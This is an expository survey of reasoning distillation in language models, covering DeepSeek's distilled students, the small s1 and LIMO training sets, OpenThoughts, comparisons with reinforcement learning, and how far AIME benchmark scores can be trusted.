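# How few training examples suffice to distill long-chain reasoning into models

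## Reasoning distillation and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models

Reasoning distillation trains a language model to work through hard problems at length. A stronger model, the teacher, writes out its solutions in full, and another model, the student, learns to reproduce them. The method spread quickly in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 along with six students trained on about 800,000 samples. Within weeks, two other groups reported strong scores on competition mathematics after training one model, s1, on 1,000 examples and another, LIMO, on 817. Whether so few examples are enough, and for what, depends on how this training changes a model and how well the tests measure that change. This section starts with DeepSeek's students because many later studies compare their own models with them.

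### How a model learns from reasoning traces

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, that text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. A starting model may therefore have been trained on plenty of worked solutions before it gets any examples from a teacher model, which matters a good deal when there are only hundreds of those examples.

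A reasoning trace is the long written working that a reasoning model produces before its answer. In one of DeepSeek's printed samples, the task is to find the only whole number n for which a certain minimum sum is also a whole number. The model sets up the optimisation, reaches a formula, writes that it looks too simple, rechecks its steps, factors a difference of squares, and finally substitutes n = 12 to check the answer. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and the outputs with reasoning on were 5 to 20 times longer.

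Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training of pretraining on a chosen set of examples. In reasoning distillation each example is a question x and a teacher's output y, which, as *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) puts it, consists of a reasoning trace and then the answer proper. Training lowers this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

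Here p_θ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives to the teacher's next token. A token adds only 0.11 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 90%, but 4.6 if the student gives it 1%. Most of the loss therefore comes from tokens where the student would have written something else, for instance where the teacher stops to recheck a result. The formula does not reward correct answers, so correctness affects training only if someone removes traces with wrong final answers beforehand.

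Distillation in the older sense, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out in 2015, uses probabilities instead of text. At every position the student is trained to match the teacher's whole distribution q over the vocabulary, so the loss for one position becomes −Σ q(v) log p_θ(v), summed over all tokens v. A trace records only one draw from q at each position. With unlimited traces the two losses would average out to the same value, but a few hundred traces contain one route through each problem and none of the teacher's near-alternatives. But training on traces requires only text, so the teacher's weights can stay secret, and the teacher and student can come from different companies and use different tokenizers.

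In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL), a model learns from its own attempts, which a program checks, rather than from a teacher's text. In DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. RL therefore depends on the model sometimes succeeding already, while a student can learn from a teacher's trace even for a problem it has never solved.

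### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek first used RL to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of its teacher, without any reasoning traces to imitate. RL raised the model's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, the 30 questions from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the teacher itself, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating RL with supervised fine-tuning. It later trained the student models on the same data it had assembled for R1's main fine-tuning round.

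DeepSeek generated the reasoning part of that data by sampling several solutions to each question from a checkpoint partway through R1's training. It kept the correct solutions and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The dataset is usually described as 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the exact total as 804,745: 395,285 samples in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 in general tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. Mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens each, and the whole set contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

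The students started from open models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned each for two to three passes over the data, in batches of 64. It left out an RL stage to show the effect of distillation alone, though it expected that adding one would raise the scores substantially.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
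|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
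| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

These are DeepSeek's own figures from 2025. They show pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, as a percentage. MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

The 32B student came within about seven points of its teacher on AIME 2024, with 32 billion parameters against 671 billion. The smallest student, at 1.5B, beat GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, by a wide margin on both mathematics tests, but trailed it by 16 points on both science questions and code. So the 800,000 samples helped the 1.5B model mostly in mathematics, which it had already specialized in before distillation. The effect of the starting model also shows in the 7B student, which had a maths-trained base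 too and scored above the slightly larger Llama student on AIME.

DeepSeek's results table compares the distilled models with commercial models but omits the base models they were trained from. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports scores for two of those base models. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 11.3% and its distilled version 28.7%; at 7B, the scores were 20.7% and 52.3%. The base models were limited to 4,096 output tokens, so a little of the gain may come from the distilled models' higher limit.

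### Distillation against RL on a small model

DeepSeek also tested whether RL, which had produced R1, could produce a small model without a teacher. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company ran RL on Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its best Qwen student, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of over five million attempts. The French company Mistral made a similar comparison at 24B in *Magistral* (2025), with Mistral Small 3 as the small model and its own Magistral Medium as the teacher.

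| Test | DeepSeek 32B, RL alone | DeepSeek 32B, distilled | Mistral 24B, RL alone | Mistral 24B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2025 | | | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| GPQA | 55.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 46.4 | 52.2 |

In DeepSeek's experiment, distillation beat RL on all four tests, averaging 71.55 against 58.45. AIME and code account for about four fifths of the difference. DeepSeek concluded that small models that rely on RL need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

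Mistral's averages are much closer, at 60.71 for distillation and 58.91 for RL over the nine results it lists. Much of that small lead comes from two results scored by majority vote over 64 attempts. Without them the averages are nearly equal, at 54.24 and 53.83. RL did better on science and MATH-500, while distillation did better on code. Mistral presents this as a contradiction of DeepSeek's finding, and it does count against any general rule that small models cannot get far by RL. It is weaker evidence against DeepSeek's particular result, because the set-ups differ. Mistral's teacher was weaker than R1 (73.6% on AIME 2024 against 79.8%), so its student had less to gain. However, Mistral picked the fine-tuned checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2024, which favors distillation on that test.

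Other groups have also got better results than DeepSeek from RL on Qwen2.5-32B. A group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reports in *DAPO* (2025) that plain GRPO took this base model only to 30% on AIME 2024. After several changes to the algorithm, such as skipping questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) then beat that score with another method in *VAPO*. DAPO's 50% is still more than 20 points below the distilled model's score.

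The evidence at 7B also tends to favour distillation over RL, as DeepSeek's does. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' common evaluation, three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 22.7% and 30.7% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's student, trained from the same starting model, scored 52.3%. The RL-trained models were again limited to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the student, so the gap probably overstates the difference between the methods.

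Distillation looks like the better choice for a small model when a much stronger teacher already exists. But the 32B comparison doesn't count the large RL run that produced the teacher, which also benefits the student. Nobody has shown how far RL could have taken the small model with better algorithms and more steps, and DeepSeek itself thought that further progress might require stronger base models and more RL. Developers can also combine the two methods. Mistral's strongest 24B model was fine-tuned on traces and then trained with RL, and it reached 70.7% on AIME 2024. There is also some evidence that the two methods change a model differently. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that DeepSeek's 7B student was well ahead of its starting model even when both had many attempts at each question.

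### How far to trust an AIME score

Much of the argument above rests on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. For a model whose true success rate is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, so roughly one run in three would score below 41% or above 59%.

Averaging many runs removes only part of this uncertainty. DeepSeek made 64 attempts at each question, which removes most of the chance variation between attempts but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A model that always solves the same 15 questions and never the other 15 will score 50% in every run, but it might score 40% or 60% on a different set of 30 questions.

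Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during generation. They ran nine models with 1.5B or 7B parameters on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests, using 20 seeds each, and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The upper end seems too high for a standard deviation, because chance alone should produce at most about 9 points on AIME 2024's 30 questions, and no AIME 2024 deviation in their results table exceeds 8.9. It probably describes the difference between good and bad runs. Either way, a single run can easily be off by two or three questions.

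The same model's score also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Changing the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens, shifted results by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, which cuts off the least likely tokens, shifted them by up to 8. The paper recommends averaging at least ten seeds on a test of this size and reporting the deviation with the mean. In early 2025, DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question, while the published LIMO score came from one. Even five may be too few. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 14B student at Microsoft on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini and saw two averages of five runs differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, still ask for uncertainty estimates and a full account of the prompt, sampling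 settings and token budget with every score.

By this standard, DeepSeek's numbers hold up fairly well. The two smallest Qwen students scored 28.7% and 52.3% when re-measured, close to the 28.9% and 55.5% DeepSeek published. The 25.6-point gap between distillation and RL at 32B is far too large to be sampling noise. The 2.9-point gap between the 14B and 32B students is worth less than one question, and Mistral's 0.4-point difference on the same test is too small to be meaningful.

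Repeated runs do not help if a model has already seen the questions. DeepSeek took its mathematics fine-tuning data from competitions before 2023 and filtered out text that overlapped with the tests, but it could not control what Alibaba had put into Qwen's pretraining data. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models could reconstruct questions from older mathematics tests, and that Llama-3 models were much less able to. AIME 2025 is a partial check because it came out after these models. The 7B student fell from 52.3% to 39.0% on it, but its starting model fell by nearly as much, from 20.7% to 8.7%. Harder questions would explain both drops as well as leaked older questions would, and in either case the student kept its lead over its starting model.

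As of late 2026, AIME, a high-school math contest, no longer tests the strongest models and serves mainly to compare small open ones. For example, an 8B Qwen3 model with RL training scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 56.7% on AIME 2026 in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026).

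## How many examples are enough: s1, LIMO and OpenThoughts

DeepSeek trained its students on the 800,000 samples it had already built for R1, so we can infer little from that number about how many a student needs. The number needed also depends on the goal. A developer might only want the student to reason at length and score well above its starting model, or might want it to match a particular model, such as OpenAI's o1-preview or DeepSeek's own 32B student. The most demanding goal is a training set so good that more data would bring no further gain. About 1,000 examples are clearly enough to get a 32B model reasoning at length, and students trained on that few have matched some well-known models of 2024. The claim that more data would add little has much weaker support, and the largest experiments go against it.

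### How s1 and LIMO chose their examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly competition mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace for each one. They then cut this candidate pool to 1,000 in three stages:

1. For quality, they removed questions on which the Gemini interface had returned an error, and then those with formatting faults such as references to missing images. This left 51,581.
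2. For difficulty, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct try every question, and dropped any that either model solved. This left 24,496.
3. For diversity, they sorted the questions by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it. The weights in this draw halved with each step down a ranking by trace length, so the question with the longest trace in a subject had about an even chance of selection.

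They also included 384 questions from sources they rated highly, without putting them through the random draw. The final traces contain 4.7 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of DeepSeek's 4.3 billion. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 graded only 53.6% of the traces as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right.

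The February 2025 version of *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.1% on AIME 2024 with 817 training examples. The July revision used 800 newly selected examples and reported 63.3%, averaged over four attempts per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the February score as a single run, but it is presumably also an average, because one run over 30 questions cannot produce 57.1%.

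The revision also specifies the difficulty filter, which the February paper described only loosely. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved within four attempts. DeepSeek's 32B student model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the researchers kept the 2,125 problems that it solved only one, two or three times.

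DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and the same 32B student generated several solutions to each problem. A simple formula scored the solutions, giving 30% of the weight to length, 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might", 25% to connectives such as "therefore" and "since", and 20% to words such as "check" and "verify", with word counts adjusted for length. Ye and colleagues kept the best-scoring solution to each problem, then selected the 800 highest-scoring of these.

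This formula measures the style of a trace but not the validity of its steps. Still, it seems useful. Ye and colleagues trained students on correct solutions to the same 500 questions at five score levels, and the students did better on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 at each higher level. Longer solutions could account for part of the improvement.

s1 used 1,000 training examples and LIMO used 800, but these counts exclude the work of selecting them. LIMO's filter relied on a model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 samples, and that model also wrote some of the candidate traces.

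### What about 1,000 examples achieved

Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows their own results from 2025, as percentages, along with two models they compared themselves to.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | 26.7 | | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, adding "Wait" four times | 1,000 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
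| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| LIMO (July) | 800 | 63.3 | | 95.6 | 70.7 |
| o1-preview | | 44.6 | | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On AIME 2024, s1 went from 8 correct answers to 15. A week after releasing it, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1, which used the same 1,000 questions but with traces rewritten by DeepSeek-R1. The new traces raised the AIME 2025 score from 8 correct answers to 15, so changing the teacher made a large difference even though the number of examples stayed the same.

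Both students beat o1-preview on mathematics but trail it on science. On AIME 2024, s1.1 is 16 points behind DeepSeek's 32B student if DeepSeek's reported score for that student is right. A later results table in *s1* gives the DeepSeek student only 58.3%, which would put the two almost level. DeepSeek's figure is probably more reliable, since its scores for smaller students held up.

It is easy to train a model to write at length, but length alone does not make it accurate. In one variant of s1, Muennighoff and colleagues cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the ending from 74% of them, so the student saw far fewer examples of reasoning that led to an answer. It wrote about 20,700 tokens of reasoning per AIME question, three times as many as a student trained on complete examples, but scored 30.0% instead of 50.0%.

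### Budget forcing

Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons before it answers, with no further training. A reasoning model writes a special marker between its reasoning and its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the program running the model inserts this marker once the trace reaches a set limit, and the model answers from its reasoning so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" instead. The model then continues, often by rechecking its work. In one example from the s1 paper, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and begins to end its reasoning. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

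Adding "Wait" once raised s1's AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 53.3%, and adding it four times raised the score to 56.7%, a total gain of two questions. By six times the gains had flattened out. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model stopped too often from finishing can fall into repetitive loops, and the trace also has to fit in the model's context window. More time helps only if the model uses it to find a mistake. When they sampled s1 repeatedly and kept only attempts below a length limit, the score fell as they raised the limit. They think this is because short attempts tend to have been on the right track from the start.

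Adding "Wait" once or twice did not improve s1.1's score on either year's AIME. R1's traces may already have taught it to do the checking that "Wait" prompted in s1. The evidence for choosing "Wait" over other words is also weak, since it beat "Hmm" and "Alternatively" by a single AIME question.

### Whether more examples would have helped

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their 1,000 examples with other selections from the same pool of 59,000. A student trained on their 1,000 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, and one trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, a difference of one question. A student trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%. One trained on 1,000 examples spread evenly over subjects, without regard to difficulty, scored 26.7%, the same as the starting model.

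That last comparison is the main evidence in *s1* that the other 58,000 examples were unnecessary, but it is weak. The 95% interval for the difference between the full pool and the chosen set runs from −13 to +20 points, so the full pool could be much better. MATH-500 gives a tighter interval, from −2.6 to +2.2, but both students score about 93% there, so there is little room for a difference. The full pool also includes the easy questions that the selection removed, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as size. The comparison therefore cannot show whether 10,000 hard questions would beat 1,000.

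Ye and colleagues came closer to testing that. They ranked their 2,125 problems by the score of each problem's best trace, and trained students on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000. The first 400 examples produced most of the gain, raising the AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.5%. The AIME score was 63.3% with 800 examples, about 64% with 1,200 and 69.6% with 2,000.

LIMO describes an early plateau beyond 800 examples, which fits its result at 1,200 but not the one at 2,000. Going from 800 to 2,000 examples raised the score by 6.3 points, slightly more than the 5.8 points from doubling 400 to 800, even though LIMO ranked the added examples lower. The gain per doubling shrank only from 5.8 points to about 4.8. Six points on AIME is about two questions, so the data do not prove a steady rise either. For scale, the two groups' AIME scores for the same untrained model, 16.5% and 26.7%,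 are three questions apart.

LIMO's other evidence is a comparison with OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of 114,000 traces written by R1. Ye and colleagues trained the same starting model on it and report 50.2% on AIME 2024, 80.6% on MATH-500 and 80.5% on AMC23, an easier 40-question contest. The average is 70.4%, compared with 85.1% for LIMO. But *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset team's own 32B model averaged 83.7% on the same three tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 88.3% on MATH-500 for a 7B student trained on this data, so 80.6% for a 32B student looks far too low.

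The cause is unclear, but one possibility is the program that extracts the final answer from a model's output. When Guha and colleagues changed this program, one 7B student's MATH-500 score rose from 55.0% to 82.2%. With their figure, LIMO's lead shrinks from about 15 points to 1. Doing about as well on mathematics with 800 examples as with 114,000 is still impressive, but it is no longer evidence that the larger set is worse.

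The best evidence that more data helps comes from smaller students. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a good recipe for training data. For the winning choice at each stage, they trained students on sets of 316 to 31,600 examples and found a strong positive correlation between set size and score, though the trend was less clear in science. They then built OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million examples. On AIME 2024, the student scored 15.0% without this training, 54.3% with 100,000 examples and 69.0% with all 1.2 million. On AIME 2025, which they had not used to choose the recipe, the scores were 8.0%, 41.0% and 53.3%.

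Scores on two easier mathematics tests leveled off at the largest training set sizes, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, showed no trend with size. The curves also have dips and jumps that retraining did not fully explain.

Guha and colleagues also trained the 7B student on the s1.1 and LIMO data. They report that OpenThoughts3 outperformed existing datasets across data scales on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. LIMO contains only mathematics, so the comparison on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, is not a fair test of it.

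Hochlehnert and colleagues independently re-measured several student models that different groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten seeds for each AIME score. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 | 38.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 80.8 | 48.2 |
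| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 ± 4.3 | 18.0 ± 4.8 | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 | 55.6 |
| OpenThoughts2 | about 1 million | 53.0 ± 4.6 | 41.0 ± 5.0 | 81.6 | 46.9 |

On AIME 2024, the 1,000 examples of s1.1 produced about a sixth of the gain that a million examples produced. They did about as well as 17,000 examples on both AIME tests, so careful selection can make up for having fewer examples, to some extent. But these sets differ in their questions and filtering as well as their size, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. The student trained on a million examples did worse than the one trained on 114,000 on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the developers had not reported results on those three tests, and suspect the developers of fitting the data to the tests they did report.

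There is less evidence for 32B models, but it supports the same conclusion. Guha and colleagues report that the first student trained on public data to match DeepSeek's 32B student on standard tests used about a million examples.

### Which examples to choose

The three projects agree that hard questions make better training data. Guha and colleagues kept the code questions that a language model rated hardest and the mathematics questions that a model answered at greatest length. These selections beat random choice by about 6 points in code and 4 in mathematics. Ye and colleagues compared three sets of 500 problems with traces from R1, and the hardest set beat the easiest by 16 points on AIME 2024. But the hardest set consisted of past AIME problems, so familiarity with the contest may explain some of the difference.

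s1 and OpenThoughts disagree more about diversity. It was one of the three criteria for s1, but Guha and colleagues got their best results from only one or two question sources. For code questions, using 16 sources instead of two lowered the average score across all tests from 41.3% to 36.4%. The extra sources were also ranked lower, so the drop is better evidence that weaker questions hurt than that variety does. A single source can also cover many subjects. Variety in the answers may partly replace variety in the questions. OpenThoughts3 has 16 answers per question, so its 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions.

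Wrong answers in the training data seem to do less harm than expected. In mathematics, students averaged 61.4% when trained on answers a GPT model had verified and 64.8% when trained on a random selection of the same size. This fits s1's success with a training set in which barely half the traces were correct. But the effect may depend on the student. For OpenThoughts-114k, checking the answers lowered the 7B student's mathematics average from 64.6% to 62.0% and raised the 32B student's from 81.4% to 83.7%.

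A stronger model is not always a better teacher. QwQ-32B scores below DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, but the 7B student averaged 71.6% in mathematics when trained on QwQ-32B's traces and 64.8% when trained on R1's. On s1's questions, traces from Claude 3.7 produced a student that scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for R1's traces. Long traces with rechecking appear to matter. When Guha and colleagues removed the self-reflection from 12,000 traces, the average length fell from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 34.0% to 5.0%.

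Selection has brought much smaller gains with newer students that can already reason at length. In *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) picked 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000, favoring those that required skills the student was weak in. They also added a list of the required skills to each solution. Together, these changes beat 1,000 random examples by 1.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.4 on Qwen3-8B, averaged over five mathematics tests. Selection alone added only 0.5 and 0.4 points. The published s1 and LIMO sets did slightly worse than random examples on Qwen3-4B.

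Training Qwen3-4B on all 100,000 examples lowered its average from 67.1% to 58.1%. The number of examples may not explain the whole drop, which weakens the result as evidence for small sets. Zhang and colleagues cut training examples off at 8,192 tokens, and a shorter cut-off had badly hurt s1. The traces also came from R1, and a model that already reasoned well may have had little to learn from them.

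*Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (Kim, Cho and Han, October 2026) reported strong results with 50,000 examples, up to 12 times fewer than comparable models used. Two teachers criticized and revised each other's traces, judge models scored each step, and an algorithm joined the best steps into new traces. The 1.5B student then learned from pairs of better and worse traces instead of through plain supervised fine-tuning, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 28.9% to 46.9%. But the student was DeepSeek's 1.5B model, which had already been trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples before it saw these 50,000.

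## Whether the examples teach reasoning or draw out what the model already has

A thousand worked solutions is very few to learn competition mathematics from. The usual explanation for why they help a model so much is elicitation, meaning that the model already has the ability and the examples bring it out. On this view, the number of examples a developer needs depends mainly on what the model learned in pretraining. Alternatively, the examples may teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, in which case adding more examples should keep helping.

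The idea that fine-tuning draws out what a model already has is older than reasoning distillation. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, which was enough to make it a competent chat assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues challenged this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on sets of increasing size and tested them on questions with right and wrong answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had relied largely on people's preferences between responses. A handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but mathematics scores kept rising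 as the sets grew.

Ye and colleagues extended LIMA's idea to reasoning and named LIMO after LIMA. They hypothesize that if pretraining has covered a field thoroughly, a few well-designed demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning in that field, however complex the task. The demonstrations serve as "cognitive templates", and the long trace gives the model room to apply what it knows. This argument assumes that the model already has the knowledge and that the examples supply form more than content. If both are true, almost no data might be enough.

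### Does the student already have the knowledge?

Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 800 examples. It has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but Alibaba improved the pretraining data for Qwen2.5, particularly in mathematics and code. After training, the older model scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH-500, while the newer one scored 63.3% and 95.6%. The older model therefore gained at most 9 points on AIME, compared with 47 for the newer one.

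This is strong evidence that the examples only work on a suitable starting model, but weaker evidence that the older model's problem was a lack of knowledge. The newer pretraining data may also have taught Qwen2.5 habits of reasoning, or included some of the contest questions.

Model size also matters. After training on LIMO's examples, a 3B student scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 (3 correct answers in 120 attempts), and a 72B student scored 68.3%. Training on the s1.1 data similarly added 30 points at 32B, but less than 7 at 7B when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-measured that student. Larger models know more, but they may also be better at keeping track of a long argument, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of knowledge.

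Very small student models often do better with short solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, generated the long solutions, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated the short ones. The table shows each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

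| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
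| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Mixing one long trace with every four short ones worked better than either kind alone. It raised the Qwen 3B student to 45.9% and the Llama 3B student to 35.1%. Of the ratios tried, this one had the best average on the same tests, so the margin is probably slightly overstated.

One comparison in this study used two Qwen models of the same size, 1.5B. The one specialized in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general one, which suggests that knowledge of the field matters apart from size. DeepSeek's smallest student, which also started from a mathematics model, learned well from long traces when it had 800,000 samples. So small models can learn to reason at length, but a few thousand examples may not be enough for them.

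### Does form matter more than content?

If the examples only show the student model how to work through a problem, errors in them should do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* by damaging traces. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version. To test the effect of wrong answers, they used an equal number of traces that had ended in one. To change the structure, they had a Llama model split each trace into steps at each point of backtracking, self-checking or change of approach. They shuffled, deleted or inserted steps but left the final written solution unchanged.

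| Training traces | Average of four tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| All "wait"-type wording removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 26.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
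| Steps inserted throughout | 44.5 | 10.0 |

A student can learn a lot from traces full of false arithmetic if the steps come in a sensible order. Shuffling all the steps eliminated the average gain. Deleting them all, which left only the polished solutions, made the student worse than its starting model.

But the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates the result. Randomizing every digit did more damage than any structural change. Even losses of 3 or 4 points from a score of 66 are large relative to the 9.6 points that training on correct traces had added. Wrong answers erased a third of that gain, and randomizing 70% of the digits erased nearly half. These losses are uncertain, since removing 20% of the "wait"-type wording hurt more than removing 50%, which is probably noise.

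Structure and content are also hard to separate. A trace with a wrong final answer may contain mostly correct steps. A shuffled trace loses some of its content, because a step may use a result before the trace derives it. The experiment shows that student models can learn from traces with many local errors, but not that the content of the steps is unimportant.

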